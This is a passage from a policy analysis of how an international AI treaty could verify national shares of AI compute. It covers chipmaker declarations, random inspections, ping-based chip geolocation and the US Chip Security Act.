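Few companies would have to take part, and the secretariat could check the designers' declarations against TSMC's packaging records. If Nvidia declared 5 million chips for a year in which TSMC packaged 5.5 million for it, the companies would have to explain the other half million as waste, unsold stock or an omission. The same comparison could settle how many Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, which data on the memory supply could not.

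Chipmakers already hold much of this information, and some have published unit counts. Nvidia can recognise its newer chips individually. Its Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American export-control auditors, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Records get worse after the first sale. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to follow a production run from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse. Server builders would therefore have to add their own shipment records before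 the declarations could show which countries the chips are in.

Chipmakers would want to keep prices, customers' names and the size of each order confidential. The secretariat doesn't need the prices, and it could keep serial numbers and recipients private while publishing only totals by model and country. Competitors would still learn something new from those totals, especially about Google's TPUs.

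With full declarations from every maker outside China, the remaining uncertainty about the world total would come from Chinese chips. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 run from about 160,000 to 620,000 H100e. If its output in 2026 is equally uncertain, the combined range for the two years is 920,000 H100e wide, or just under 2% of a world total of 50 million. The current range for the world total, 40 to 60 million, is about twenty times as wide.

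### State declarations and random inspections

A state's declaration would list the AI chips running on its territory. Combined with the makers' records, it allows a much simpler calculation for the example clause:

compute share = compute that participating states declare ÷ total that chipmakers declare

The calculation needs nothing from states outside the treaty, except an estimate of Chinese-made chips if China has not joined. But the declared total and the chipmakers' total must cover the same chips. At the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were running if installation took three months. A group with 72% of the running chips would have declared 11.5 million, only 58% of the chipmakers' total. Counting only chips delivered at least six months before the measurement date in both totals would remove most of this mismatch.

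Inspectors can check a declaration by visiting a random sample of its entries. If a fraction p of the entries is false and inspectors check n of them, then

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 5% of the entries false, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95^59, or just over 95%.

| False entries | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
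| 1% | 299 |

These numbers hold for any long list. Inspectors need fewer checks on a short list, such as 45 when five of 100 entries are false.

Inspectors should draw serial numbers at random rather than buildings. If they drew buildings, they would be as likely to visit a room with 20 chips as a campus with a million H100e, even though an error at the campus would distort the country's estimated share far more.

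If all 59 checks are clean, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the declared compute is false. That much error is still too large for the example clause. If the United States declared 72% of the world's compute and 5% of its declaration was false, its true share would be 3.6 points lower. With 299 clean checks, the possible error falls to 0.7 points.

Estimating the share of entries that are false requires checking more entries than finding one false entry does. If inspectors found three false entries among 59 checked, their best estimate would be that 5% of all entries are false, but the 90% interval would run from roughly 1% to 13%.

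Random checks cannot reveal an undeclared site, because inspectors choose sites from the declaration. Suppose a state has 55 data centres and declares 50 of them accurately. Inspectors could visit all 50, find every chip in place and still know nothing about the other five. Those would show up only as a gap between the number of chips that makers shipped to the country and the number the state declared.

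Nanos and colleagues report a gap of this kind today. For as long as SemiAnalysis has tracked the supply chain, significantly more GPUs have left it than data centres outside China report installing. China also records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of that difference has the same innocent causes as the difference between Malaysian and Chinese records. Inspectors could use serial numbers to work out how much of the gap is AI chips, by looking up when each chip they found left the factory and who received it.

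### Registers and hidden stocks

Papers on AI agreements usually combine these declarations into a chip register. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global compute registry with a chain of custody for each chip and identity checks on buyers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would link a central register to regular checks of each chip's location.

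*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. Scher and colleagues cite that study and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) in support of a plan to locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them.

Scher and colleagues would find existing stocks by combining mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence work, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Challenge inspections are visits to suspected sites, declared or not.

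Their agreement would forbid more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. A limit that low may help prevent secret training, but it is stricter than measuring national shares requires. One percentage point of a world stock of 50 million H100e is 500,000 H100e, so it would take over 31,000 unregistered sites of 16 H100e each to change a share by that much. If registration started at 1,000 H100e, it would still take 500 missing sites to cause a one-point error, and inspectors would have far fewer small server rooms to check.

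### Chips that report their own location

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown's CSET in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment of whether chips can report their location. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, which times network signals or "pings", met all four criteria.

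A trusted server at a known location can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Indirect routes and busy equipment slow the reply, so the true distance is usually shorter. Using several servers in different places narrows down the chip's location. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

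CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, gives a more cautious 50 miles in *The Chip Security Act*. Either is accurate enough to show which country most chips are in, but not for chips near some borders. Johor Bahru is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a ping could not reliably show that a chip there was in Malaysia. This matters only if one of the two countries has joined the treaty and the other has not.

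A reply also shows that the chip is switched on and connected, which helps with a clause that counts only running chips. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because a chip in a crate, a broken chip and a chip on a closed network all fail to reply. Pings also cannot show who is using a chip. This does not affect a count by location, but it is a central objection in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, since a GPU in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

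On cost, CSET concludes that a system would be "feasible but non-trivial". The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. IAPS had estimated that a basic, purely software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, but CSET wants a more elaborate one, with a central body that knows the intended location of every chip, a trusted third party to run the servers, and inspectors to follow up leads. CSET also warns that supporters have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks.

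Nvidia's location-tracking tool doesn't work on many chips already in use. The tool relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself, and Voltgrid News reports that only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support it. That leaves out the 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reports that an Nvidia official said the company was examining options for older generations. A software or firmware update might allow pings on some of those chips, but only if the owners installed it. The tool also doesn't work on TPUs, Trainiums or Ascends.

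So far the tool monitors just over 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells by October 2025, so this is at most 1.4% of the GPUs it has shipped. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) based outside the United States, but gave no start date. Existing records cover some of these companies' compute especially poorly, so reports from them could help an estimator more than the same number from American data centres. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue to check shipments at customers' sites.

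### The Chip Security Act

American law does not yet require location checks, but the Chip Security Act would. The bill reached the House of Representatives in May 2025. On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July, senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

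On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his first support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress was expected to release the defence bill's final text that month.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Foster said they never put this in writing.

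Even if the bill passes, it may produce little data for a treaty. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose the method. Periodic audits without any pings would be enough. Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, which the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted regular certifications from American companies that control the chips.

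The requirement would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would therefore miss the 72% of the world's compute that is in the United States, Chinese-made chips in China, and probably any chips already installed abroad that stay where they are.

### The American band with better data

The American band can be recalculated in stages, assuming that the best estimate stays at 72%. In practice, new data would probably move it.

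In the first stage, we assume that every maker outside China declares every chip, but that estimators still have to use trade records to work out which countries the chips are in. This removes the errors in the TPU and Trainium counts and leaves the others unchanged, which narrows the band from 65–79% to 66–78%.

For the second, assume that every running Blackwell and Rubin chip outside China also reports its country. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's compute, or about 30 million of an expected 50 million H100e. Subtracting roughly 5 million for Hoppers and older chips leaves about 25 million, half of the world total. If the other half has the same national split and the same percentage errors as before, the error in the overall share also halves:

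0.5 × 6.2 = 3.1 points

The band is then 69–75%. If only half of the Blackwells and Rubins report, it is 67–77%.

The third assumes that the United States has joined and declared its chips, and that inspectors have found no false entries in 299 random checks. Undetected false entries could still mean that the true share is 0.7 points lower than estimated, and uncertainty about Chinese-made chips could add an error of about 0.7 points either way. Treating these errors as independent gives a band of about one point either way.

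| Data | American share | Is it above 75%? |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimates | 65–79% | unclear |
| Full maker declarations | 66–78% | unclear |
| Location reports from newer Nvidia chips as well | 69–75% | probably not |
| American declaration with 299 clean checks as well | 71–73% | no |

The top of the last band also assumes that the United States' declaration is complete. If the declaration omits anything, the true share is higher, and the error would delay the pause.

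Maker declarations would do much less to narrow China's band, which is 6–14% for the end of 2025. Removing the error in the world total would move each end by less than half a percentage point, because most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Location reports would help more, since they could replace the guessed detection rate. If every Blackwell outside China had to report its location, the number that failed to do so would be the most that could have been smuggled. Inspectors could then check how many were missing by visiting a sample of the sites where those chips were supposed to be.

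### Whether states would allow the checks

Governments have good reasons to refuse declarations and chip tracking. An enemy could use a full list of data centres to choose targets, and some of the chips are used for military or intelligence work. Many states also distrust tracking technology that comes from a rival. In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, including alleged location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The Chip Security Act's supporters point out that the bill rules out kill switches, but a promise in American law is unlikely to reassure Beijing. CSET's design would meet the same distrust in a treaty, because BIS would have to certify the third party that runs its servers, and China would want to help choose that operator.

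States that join, however, have a reason to be counted. Under the example clause, compute that a participating state refuses to show stays in the world total but drops out of the participants' share. Suppose the United States and China hold 41 million of the world's 50 million H100e, or 82%. If China keeps inspectors away from sites with 2 million, the verified share falls to 39 million, or 78%. With X at 80, the pause would not begin. A government that joined because it wanted the other side to stop would therefore hurt its own aim by hiding chips. It might want to overstate its holdings instead, but random inspections are good at catching that.

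Companies can have similar reasons to cooperate. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs, although he worried about delays for honest buyers.

The incentive fails for a state that has ratified the treaty but now wants to delay the pause. The treaty could limit this problem by using chipmakers' shipment records for any participating state that turns inspectors away. That would work well for the United States, whose chips come from companies that would already be declaring them, but badly for China. Nobody outside China has a reliable count of Huawei's output, and smuggled chips are first shipped to a recipient in another country.
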